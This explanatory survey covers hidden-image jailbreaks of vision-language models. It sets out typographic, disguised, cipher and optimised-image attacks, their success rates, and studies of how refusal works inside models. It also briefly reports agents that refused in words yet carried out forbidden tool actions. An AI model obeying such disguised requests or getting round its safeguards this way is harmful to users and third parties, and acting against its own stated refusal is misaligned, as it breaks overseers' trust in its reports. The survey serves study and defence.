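# Hidden-image jailbreaks of multimodal models: how they work, how vulnerability databases record them, and how they are reproduced

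## What a hidden-image jailbreak is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Before release, its developer gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what this training should make it refuse. In a hidden-image jailbreak, an image that looks harmless to a person or to a filter contains all or part of the harmful request.

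As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user types a question asking who the murderer is in one such book, and the model declines to answer. The user then writes the same question on paper and uploads a photo of the paper, and the model names the murderer.

A similar attack works in text alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a chatbot that censors a forbidden word in plain English but gives out the information when the word is written as ASCII art, a drawing made of keyboard characters. The guide points out that the two prompts mean the same thing and that the system should have treated them alike.

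### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. All later computation uses these embeddings, so a vision-language model has to turn a picture into lists of numbers of the same length.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that processes images in a way many later models share. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the steps. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into small square patches. An image encoder called CLIP converts the patches into vectors that describe what they show, and an adapter maps those vectors into the language model's input space.

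For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into patches of 14 by 14 has 224 / 14 = 16 patches per side, or 16 × 16 = 256 in total. Each patch contains 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The encoder produces a vector *z*ᵢ for each patch *i*. The adapter, which in its simplest form is a single learned matrix *W*, then computes *h*ᵢ = *W z*ᵢ, which has the same length as a word embedding. If the user's typed message has *M* tokens, the language model receives one sequence of 256 + *M* vectors, with the image vectors first, and generates its answer from that sequence.

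The matrix *W* is the only new part, and it needs little training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the usual first stage, in which developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter on captioned pictures until the language model can reproduce the captions.

Newer models differ in how they turn an image into tokens. The original Qwen-VL, from Alibaba, resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, while its successors let the number of visual tokens vary with the size of the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Many models also merge neighbouring patches to save computation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that compresses each 2 by 2 block of features into one token. With that merger, an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), or one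 token for every 32 by 32 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 compresses more, cutting an image of the same size into 4,096 patches and averaging them down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. Small lettering that one model reads easily may be illegible to another. Resizing also changes the pixel values before the encoder receives them, so the same attack image can reach two models in quite different condition.

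The last step is the important one for jailbreaks. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarizing Qwen2.5-VL, says that the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as any other token's embedding does. No step needs to convert writing in the picture into characters, so a text filter has no text from the picture to search.

### Where the safeguards act

An input filter is a separate program, often a language model itself, that inspects a request before the main model receives it. Safety training is built into the main model's weights, so it acts while the model produces its answer. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Vassilev and colleagues list all three among the standard defences, but warn that the filters can also be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they protect.

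A picture affects each of these differently. In the detective novel example, a filter that reads only typed messages finds nothing to block. An operator can add an image filter, but it will catch only what it recognises. Safety training still applies, because the language model processes the image vectors along with everything else, but training on text carries over poorly to images. The output filter is best placed to catch the answer, because the murderer's name is the same text however the question came in. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary text classifiers could flag harmful answers even when the request had got past image filters.

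The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker looks for an input *x* that maximises harm(*M*(*x*)), a score for the harmfulness of the model's output, while keeping tox(*x*), a score for how toxic the input looks, below a threshold ε. In a hidden-image jailbreak, the attacker uses the picture to keep tox(*x*) below ε. Whether this works depends on whether the input is scored by a program that checks typed text, a program that checks images, or a person, so "hidden" has several meanings in this literature.

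### Four senses of "hidden"

In the simplest hidden-image jailbreak, the request is written inside an image, where anyone who opens the file can read it but a text filter doesn't check. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Dyslexify* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, attributes CLIP's weakness to these attacks to its encoder's training, which matched images with written descriptions. Text in an image can make such a model mislabel an object, and it can also get a request past a safety filter.

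Other attacks split up or disguise the meaning of a request, and Azulay and colleagues built four of these. One spells out the request in invented symbols and provides a key. Two replace the revealing object or word in a scene with an innocuous one and rely on the surroundings to suggest the original. The last uses picture puzzles whose answers together supply what the typed prompt leaves out. A person could inspect each element and find little to object to, because the request emerges only when the model puts the pieces together. The attacks work only if the model is capable enough to do this.

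To make an adversarial image, an attacker uses an optimisation procedure to find a change δ to a picture *x*, often too small for a person to notice, such that *x* + δ pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour, for instance an answer that begins by agreeing. Images suit this method better than text does. Vassilev and colleagues explain that pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can use the model's gradients directly to work out which way to adjust each value, whereas text changes in whole tokens. The picture need not contain any message. Azulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single adversarial image got a model to follow many different harmful instructions, and the image is very unlikely to have contained them all. Such an image weakens the model's resistance to a request that arrives by another route, so it fits the definition of a hidden-image jailbreak only loosely,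 although researchers study it alongside the other kinds.

Steganography, by contrast, hides an exact message in a file so that an observer does not notice it. The most common version uses the least significant bit (LSB), the last binary digit of a pixel value. Changing a value from 200 to 201 flips that digit, and a difference of 1 in 255 is too small to see. The image of 224 by 224 pixels from the example has 150,528 colour values, so at one bit each it could hold 18,816 bytes, several pages of plain text. A program that reads the right bits can recover the message perfectly. There is little reason to expect a vision-language model to do so through its image encoder alone, because the encoder computes visual features and does not read out bits, and because resizing scrambles the last digits. A system that can also run code on the original file may be able to extract the message.

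Hidden-image jailbreaks have no standard classification. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, groups typographic images with typed prompts that a program has optimised. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, treats readable text in an image as ordinary text delivered through a different channel, and excludes pixel changes that carry no readable instruction. This distinction is useful because the two need different defences. Software can transcribe readable text and check it, but this doesn't work for pixel changes that contain no text.

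### Jailbreak or prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or operator. People still often confuse it with jailbreaking, a mistake the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained about. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) uses "typographic prompt injection" for adversarial text that an attacker renders as an image to bypass safety mechanisms, a description that fits a jailbreak just as well.

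In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The reader who wants the murderer's name is trying to get around the developer's rules, and nobody is harmed. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that even in serious cases it is often unclear who the victim is. It may be someone outside the conversation.

In a typical prompt injection, a third party's attack harms the user or operator. OWASP, a security non-profit, gives a mild example in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its list of the main risks of language-model applications. A job applicant plants instructions in a CV, and the employer's language model recommends the applicant regardless of what the CV actually contains. The entry also describes a version in which the instructions are in an image that accompanies harmless text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists web pages and emails as other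 places where an AI agent can pick up such instructions unprompted. Security researchers call this indirect injection.

Users can also carry out prompt injections. Suppose the ban on spoilers came from a bookshop's system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) rather than from the model's training. A customer who got around the ban would have carried out a direct prompt injection against the bookshop. This would not be a jailbreak, because the model has no safety training against discussing novels.

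Some attacks are hard to classify because they combine injection and jailbreaking. For example, a prankster could post a picture with small lettering on a recipe site that makes any assistant summarising the page swear at the reader. This is an injection because a third party is attacking and the reader is the target. But if the developer has trained the model not to swear, the lettering also has to defeat that training, as a jailbreak does. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the two as separate steps, in which an injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's context and may carry a jailbreak as its payload. Vassilev and colleagues are less consistent. Their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, but their chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques open to third parties. Damianakis and Psounis have the better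 account. They argue that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be either or both. By these definitions, the prankster's picture is both. The label matters in practice because vulnerability databases differ on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

### Access, success rates and judges

Attacks also differ in the access they require. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, which in these experiments mainly means the model's weights and therefore its gradients. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as when the attacker has the image encoder but not the language model.

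Typographic and disguised images need only black-box access. Adversarial images normally need gradients, but Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker without them can estimate them from many queries, or build the image on a model with public weights and hope that it transfers to the target. They defend white-box tests as a way to measure how robust a system is in the worst case. A white-box success is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could do to a commercial chatbot.

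Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack is scored a success, under a stated number of tries and a stated scoring rule. With *n* requests and *k* tries at each,

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in *k* tries) / *n*.

The number of tries matters because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If an attack works one time in five on every request, and the tries are independent, one try per request gives a success rate of 20% and five tries give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Rates can also have different denominators. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public prompt-injection contests achieved their objective. That figure isn't comparable to a share of requests, because it is a share of attempts, most of them by people still working out what would succeed.

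Scoring an attack requires a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Azulay and colleagues used three language models as judges. Each graded a response 0 for refusal, 1 for misunderstanding, 2 for partial compliance or 3 for full compliance. The final grade was the majority grade, or the lowest grade if all three differed. An attack succeeded on a request if any of five responses received a final grade of 3. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations, and only 24 of the 624 disagreements included both a 0 and a 3.

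The judges disagreed most often, in 221 cases, over whether a response showed misunderstanding or full compliance, meaning whether the model had talked about something else or answered the hidden request. Misunderstanding is a particular problem with pictures. An attack counts as failed whether the model refuses or never works out what the hidden request is, so a low success rate may show only that the model could not read the picture.

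## Why safety training on text does not carry over to images

A model that refused requests based only on their meaning would refuse the same request whether a user typed it or put it in an image. Researchers test this by presenting the same harmful requests in both forms and comparing how often the model complies. The rates usually differ, by anywhere from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, and some models refuse more often when the request is in an image.

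### The same request in two forms

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved whole instructions from typed text into images, using requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set covering 13 kinds of harm. The attack success rate rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points compared with typed text alone, and by less compared with versions that already put a key phrase in an image. Across all the comparisons, the average rise was 3.7 points for a Qwen model, 7.9 for an InternVL model and 9.3 for LLaVA.

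*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found a still smaller difference. On the open model InternVL3-8B, undisguised requests succeeded 3% of the time as text and 6% as images, a gap that could easily be chance with only 100 requests. The filters in front of the model mattered far more. Llama Guard 3, which checks only text, blocked 81 of 100 typed requests but none of the same requests as images. A second text-only filter blocked all 100 typed requests and none of the images. A filter that also processes images blocked 99 in either form. So when an image gets a request past a whole product, the cause may be a filter that never checked the image rather than the model's safety training.

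In these comparisons, the image version differs from the text version both in having an image and in what the image contains. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) kept the request fixed and varied only whether an uninformative image came with it. Adding the image alone shifted the point at which models refused, and not always towards compliance. Models refused some users' harmless questions about privacy or self-harm because the users had attached a photograph.

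### Four kinds of picture and their text controls

Azulay and colleagues presented the broadest matched comparison at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They first replaced the revealing words in each request with placeholders, so the typed prompt was harmless by itself and the model had to get the missing meaning from the pictures.

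Each of the four attacks has a text control. The control for the cipher in invented symbols uses nonsense words and a typed key but is otherwise built the same way. The control for the two attacks that replace an object or a word in a scene is a set of sentences in which an innocuous word stands in for the harmful one. The control for the picture puzzles is the same kind of puzzle in writing. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for the image version and then for the text control. The cipher and replacement attacks had five tries at each request.

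| Model | Symbol cipher | Replaced object | Replaced word | Picture puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 4.1 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 8.1 | 13.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 13.2 / 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5 / 89.3 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 52.2 / 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 / 15.1 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 6.3 / no control |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4 / 84.9 | 41.1 / 39.0 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 38.4 / 62.3 |
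| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2 / 86.8 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

The best-known result is from Claude Haiku 4.5, where the symbol cipher had a 41% success rate. With the text version, all five tries failed on 89% of requests, which Azulay and colleagues describe in their lay summary as the model refusing 89% of the time. Counted by individual response, Claude refused 95.2% of the text ciphers and 45.8% of the symbol ciphers. It misunderstood another 37.2% of the symbol ciphers, so the success rate understates how far refusal fell. The gap in success rates varied by subject. For cybercrime, the success rate was 6.1% with text and 72.7% with symbols, while for misinformation it was 33.3% with both.

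The rest of the table is much less one-sided. The text version succeeded more often than the image version in 12 of the 23 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models complied with more than 80% of the text ciphers, so their weakness to the cipher reflects a general weakness to disguised requests and has little to do with images. The evidence for a weakness specific to images comes from Claude's results on the cipher and from the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen models on the replacement attacks. Only the cipher has a closely matched control, because a sentence does not convey exactly the same information as a scene. The figures for replaced words are the least certain, since an appendix counts partial compliance as success for that attack and the main text does not.

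The puzzle attacks always succeeded more often as text than as pictures, mostly because the models could not solve the pictures. Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood 38.1% of the written puzzles and 70.4% of the pictures. But it refused in only 12.4% of its responses to pictures, compared with 27.1% for text. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images, and these figures support that warning.

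They also examined the internal states of the Qwen models, first looking for a "refusal direction". At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space. Subtracting the average point for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, and a model tends to refuse when its state lies further along it. In the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, the state moved furthest along this direction for harmful text, less far for openly harmful images, and hardly at all for images with the harmful object replaced.

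A second method, the logit lens, converts the model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Azulay and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 images of dangerous objects and copies edited to replace each object with something harmless. Even for the edited copies, words for the dangerous object remained likely in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the model works out the hidden meaning only after the point where it would normally decide to refuse. This explanation, which they call preliminary, doesn't account for the difference between images and text, because the text control with replaced words also didn't activate the refusal direction.

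Azulay and colleagues checked outputs with a classifier of only 0.6 billion parameters, which flagged most of the harmful answers that the symbol cipher produced and few of the refusals. The lay summary therefore urges every laboratory to check its models' outputs, although the reported test covers only one of the four attacks.

### The representation-shift account

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the harmful request stays in the typed text and the user adds an image. This is not strictly a hidden-image jailbreak, but it isolates the image's effect on refusal. Adding a blank image to prompts from HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with matching pictures, raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%.

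Their explanation is that the image moves the model's internal state out of the region that goes with refusal. To measure this, they take the state *h* at the last token of the prompt, at a given layer. They average it over harmful prompts that the model refused (μ_ref) and over harmful prompts that it answered (μ_jail). The jailbreak direction is the line from one average to the other, scaled to length 1:

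*d* = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖.

The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image's effect that lies along this line:

*s* = (*h*(image and text) − *h*(text alone)) · *d*.

Dividing *s* by the total length of the change makes the shift comparable across prompts. If adding a picture moves the state by 10 units, with a component of 4 units along *d*, the normalised shift is 0.4. This value tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless prompts. Fifty examples of each outcome were enough to estimate the direction reliably.

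Wei and colleagues made these measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. In the middle and deep layers of all three, a simple linear classifier could almost perfectly separate harmless prompts, refused prompts and successful jailbreaks. On LLaVA, they also covered harmful pictures with varying amounts of random noise. The shift and the success rate both grew as more of the harmful picture remained visible. Both were also larger when the picture matched the text more closely.

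These results show only correlation, so a further experiment tested causation by changing the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B while keeping the prompts and images the same. Removing the component that the image had added along *d* cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES and from 81.4% to 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Removing half of it gave intermediate rates of 46.2% and 52.5%, while removing an equally large component in a random direction barely changed the rates. Shifting the state along *d* for prompts that the model had refused made between 67.7% and 80.1% of them succeed, compared with at most 1.6% for a shift in a random direction.

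The push shows that the direction controls refusal in this model. The removal is the more informative test because it takes away only what the image contributed, and it stops most of the jailbreaks. It is good causal evidence, but only about one old model. On the same type of picture from HADES, the success rate before any intervention was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so there are few jailbreaks to explain in the newest of these models. Promptfoo's *VLM Image-Shift Jailbreak*, a database entry that summarises the paper, records no independent reproduction.

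### What triggers refusal

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an input make a model refuse. They used ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and combined 472 harmful requests with three kinds of typed prompt and eight image conditions, which ranged from no image to an image of the request written out as text.

When the typed prompt was neutral and the harm was only in the image, the models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful scenes and between 61% and 100% of images that showed the request as readable text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the scenes and 89.2% of the written requests. These models were therefore less vulnerable to typographic images than to ordinary pictures. Their safety training on text seems to apply once they have read the words in an image, which suggests that simple typographic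 attacks such as FigStep would work less well on them. But Li and colleagues chose requests that models reliably refuse as typed text, so the result may not hold for borderline requests.

They then searched the language-model part of each system for individual neurons that cause refusal. They first picked out neurons whose activity differed between refused harmful prompts and answered safe ones. For each candidate, they replaced its activity with its average on safe prompts and measured whether refusal became less likely. They repeated the search after switching off the neurons they had already found, because other neurons can take over when one stops working.

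This search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, at most about 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. It also lowered refusal of harmful scenes paired with a neutral prompt, by 20 points on average. The same search using images found at most nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect. Refusing a harmful picture therefore seems to depend partly on neurons that the model also uses to refuse typed requests.

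Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal of images is spread over at least 50 directions in the model's internal space, compared with about five for text. The evidence for this is weaker. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 image-related directions cut refusals by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions cut them by 25. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, removing 5 image-related directions cut refusals by 22 points, and removing 50 cut them by only 28.

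### Rival explanations

The most common explanation is that safety data consists mostly of text. Azulay and colleagues give this explanation in their lay summary, but for closed models it is an inference, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Earlier work cited in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) suggests that converting a picture for the language model may put it outside the region where the safety mechanism activates. Li and colleagues' results with readable text fit this explanation, since refusal recovers when the picture contains words. But a cipher in nonsense words is also text, and several models followed it almost as readily as the symbol version. Safety training therefore seems to carry over poorly to unfamiliar forms of a request in general, including images.

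Training a model to handle images might instead damage its existing ability to refuse harmful requests. Checking this requires comparing models on text alone, and the evidence from *PolyJailbreak* is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 400 harmful text instructions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. LLaVA complied with 45.0% and Vicuna with 36.5%. LLaVA also gave less attention to the harmful keywords in an example request. In a second text-only test, however, the paper reports 37.0% for LLaVA, about the same as Vicuna. Any such damage is also avoidable. The developers of Llama 3.2-Vision froze the language model and added separate image layers designed to do nothing when there is no image.

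Damage of this kind would lower refusal with or without an image, so it can't explain why one model refuses a typed request and then complies when the user adds a blank image. In Wang and colleagues' second test, a white image raised the attack success rate on LLaVA from 37.0% to 64.5%, so most of the effect arises when the model processes the image. Four of the ten models that Li and colleagues studied are natively multimodal, meaning they were not built by adding vision to a finished language model. These four also had many text neurons and few or no visual ones.

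Helpfulness may also compete with refusal. Azulay and colleagues cite *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper on text attacks that named competing objectives as one of two ways safety training fails. A puzzle or picture gives the model a task, and the model may complete it instead of refusing. Li and colleagues saw somewhat similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding a harmful image to a harmful typed request lowered the model's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the image before complying. This is suggestive, but a proper test would vary how engaging the task is while keeping the request equally recognisable, and none of these experiments did that.

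Wei and colleagues question the remaining possibility, that the model decodes the request without recognising it as harmful. They propose that models recognise the harm but fail to refuse, and cite as evidence the separate internal states and the safety warnings that many harmful answers contained. They attribute a version of the other view to earlier studies, which found that models struggle to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones when the harm is only in the picture. They object that those studies also changed the typed wording, so the image may not have been responsible, and that a picture is a poor way of conveying something like fraud.

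The warnings are weak evidence, because the keyword list used to find them includes phrases such as "please note that", which appear in all sorts of answers. The internal states are better evidence, but they come from prompts with the harm in the typed text, so the model did not have to decode it from an image. When Wei and colleagues moved the harm into the picture, removing the shift on LLaVA lowered the attack success rate on HADES only from 67.0% to 35.3%. Some of the remaining attacks could have succeeded because the model did not recognize the harm. However, the same step lowered the rate from about 67% to 9.2% on ShareGPT4V and 3.6% on InternVL-Chat, so on those two models the shift accounts for most successful attacks even when the harm is in the picture.

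The measurements by Wang and colleagues do not fit the recognition view well. They calculated how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie inside a model, relative to the spread within each group. A white image reduced this separation from 0.45 to 0.34 in LLaVA and from 1.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.2-Vision. Wang and colleagues say that lower separation generally goes with more jailbreaks, but in Llama, where separation fell proportionally more, the jailbreak success rate also fell, from 24.25% to 15.0%.

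No single explanation covers all these cases. When the harmful request is typed and the image only accompanies it, the model receives the harmful words as text, and the shift away from refusal is the best-supported explanation, at least in older models. When the request is disguised, a failure to recognise it is more plausible, because the refusal direction stayed inactive whether the disguise was in text or in a picture. Text-heavy safety data could cause both problems. Developers can test this by adding images to the safety data, and *Compositional Unalignment* cites earlier work in which a small set of safety examples restored refusal. But extra training could also repair damage from visual training, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

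### When only the output changes

Safety training can also fail to carry over from text output to image output. In *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to the image model Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview, asking once for a text reply and once for an image containing text. In all eight categories of harm, the model complied more often when asked for an image, with an average gap of 43.8%. Both versions of each request were typed, so difficulty reading images cannot explain the gap.

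The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because it was measured on one model with one try per request. The two versions can also be read as different tasks. The text version is easier to read as a question that needs an answer, while the image version can be read as an instruction to copy the request itself onto a picture, which would count as compliance without providing harmful information.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a similar split in AI agents, which can act through software tools as well as reply. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 still carried out the forbidden action in 211 of the 266 cases (79.3%) where it refused in words. Claude did so in 7.2% of its refusals. The split appeared without any images, which again suggests that the way models learn to refuse depends partly on the form of an exchange.

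### From open models to closed ones

Researchers can read and change internal states only in open models, so the evidence about mechanisms comes from models such as LLaVA, InternVL, Llama and Qwen. Azulay and colleagues found the clearest gap between the symbol cipher and its text control in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose internals they could not examine. They analyzed the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B, which followed the cipher and the control about equally often, and they studied the replacement attack instead of the cipher. Their analysis therefore does little to explain the gap in Claude Haiku 4.5.

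*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that the internal organisation of refusal differs substantially between architectures. In all the models studied, however, safety instructions led the model to decline questions about images that it could otherwise answer, and suppressing the refusal-related states restored the answers. It is therefore reasonable to expect that closed models also have a separable refusal mechanism, but not that an image will affect it in the same way.

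With a closed model, outside researchers can only vary the input and count refusals. Such experiments cannot establish how training produced a behavior, so *The Uncontrolled Variable* claims only that models' behavior depends on whether an image is attached.

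## Experiments with readable, disguised and optimised images

There are two kinds of laboratory attack. In the first, the model has to read the picture or work out what it means, so the attack depends on how well the model understands images. These attacks have worked on commercial models that outsiders can only query. In the second, a program adjusts the pixels until they push the model towards a chosen answer. These optimised images work very reliably on models with public weights, but researchers disagree about how well they work on other models.

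### The test sets

Most of these experiments take their harmful requests from a few public collections. SafeBench has 500 requests, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the requests and released the collection in 2023 with an attack called FigStep. MM-SafetyBench, by Xin Liu and colleagues (2024), has 1,680 requests in 13 categories. Each request comes with three kinds of picture, which makes 5,040 pairs of text and image. AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful instructions, comes from research on text attacks.

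Some of SafeBench's requests are barely harmful. Three of its ten topics are legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation, and many models will answer such questions without a jailbreak. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) breaks down FigStep's results on GPT-4o by topic. FigStep succeeded on 82% to 90% of the requests in those three topics and on an average of 7.4% in the other seven, for an overall rate of 30.6%. The three topics therefore accounted for about five in six of its successes.

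Researchers handle this problem differently. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the three advice topics out of SafeBench. Wang and colleagues kept them in SafeBench but reduced MM-SafetyBench to the 1,180 requests that a language model rated as serious violations, which cut the financial-advice category from 167 requests to 31. Two success rates "on SafeBench" may therefore refer to different sets of requests.

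GPT-4 also wrote the requests in MM-SafetyBench. A success rate on either collection measures how a model responds to a language model's examples of harmful requests. It can't show how often people attempt these attacks, or whether anyone has used one to do harm.

### FigStep and HADES

FigStep is one of the simplest typographic attacks. Its image shows the request as the heading of an unfinished list, and a harmless typed message asks the model to complete the list. A filter that checks only typed text misses the request, and the task looks routine. MM-SafetyBench introduced an attack that combines a generated picture of the request's subject with the request's key words as written text. HADES, which a team led by Yifan Li published in 2024, uses a language model to make the generated picture more harmful, then adds written key words and a strip of optimised noise, so it is partly a typographic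 attack and partly an optimised one.

These attacks worked well against early open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but much less well against the leading commercial models of late 2024. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FigStep succeeded on 92.6% of SafeBench requests with Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, but on only 33.0% with GPT-4o and 16.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HADES, tested on its own set of requests, succeeded on 40.9% with Qwen-VL-Max, 4.0% with GPT-4o and 0.1% with Claude. The test put HADES at a slight disadvantage, because the noise in its images had been optimised for LLaVA-1.5-7B rather than for the models tested.

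Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. One is that the harmful content is plainly visible. As models get better at reading text in images, and as developers extend safety training to images, models can recognise a harmful request written in an image about as easily as a typed one. This fits the results of Li, Zhang and colleagues in the previous section, where ten open models mostly refused requests written out in an image. Images of plain text are also the easiest for a filter to check, since software can transcribe them.

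The other reason is that the typed message is neutral, so the model can complete the list harmlessly. When the heading was for a list of self-harm methods, GPT-4o filled the list with mindfulness, exercise and journaling. The judge gave this answer 3 out of 5, which counted as a failed attack. A judge that only searched for words of refusal would have counted the attack as a success.

FigStep still works on some small models. Cui and colleagues tested it without the three advice topics and found that it raised the success rate from 46.0% with no attack to 88.3% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and from 14.3% to 54.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li, Zhang and colleagues found high refusal rates, but the choice of requests probably explains most of the difference. They used only requests that models reliably refuse as typed text, whereas the models Cui's team tested complied with many SafeBench requests without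 any attack.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep on newer commercial models and measured success rates of 17.3% on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which also has advice categories, so even these modest rates may partly reflect requests that the models would have answered anyway.

### Multi-Modal Linkage

If readable text in the image would reveal the request, an attacker can disguise the text and have the model restore it. Wang and colleagues' Multi-Modal Linkage attack works this way. The image shows the request mirrored, rotated, encoded in base64 (a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters), or with its revealing words replaced by innocuous ones. The typed message explains how to undo the disguise, gives a hint for checking the result, and presents the task as part of a work of fiction.

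Neither the image nor the typed message contains the request in readable form. The full request first appears in the model's answer, after the model has started the task. To catch the request, an input filter would have to undo the disguise, and safety training would have to make the model stop partway through its answer.

The team first searched the responses for refusal words such as "sorry" and counted any match as a failed attack. GPT-4o-mini then graded the remaining responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. As a check, the team also used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, on the 307 SafeBench requests that the classifier considered unsafe. The table gives the attack success rates in percent for FigStep and the mirrored version of Multi-Modal Linkage.

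| Model | FigStep, GPT-4o-mini as judge | FigStep, Llama Guard 3 as judge | Mirrored text, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Mirrored text, Llama Guard 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 6.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 13.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.6 | 3.3 | 69.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 92.6 | 89.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues say that the two judges agree, which is true for Multi-Modal Linkage on three of the four models. But FigStep's rate on GPT-4o falls from 33.0% with the first judge to 6.2% with the second. This is probably due more to the change of requests than to the change of judge, since 6.2% is close to FigStep's 7.4% average on the seven more harmful topics. If so, the first judge's figures understate how much better the disguised attack was than FigStep.

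Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant model, with attack success rates ranging from 69.4% for mirrored text down to 22.4% for base64. The team suspects that Anthropic had trained Claude against base64 attacks. Claude may also have often failed to decode the text, in which case better decoding would make the attack stronger. On OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the success rate was 64.4% with swapped words and 49.4% with rotated text, compared with 34.8% for FigStep.

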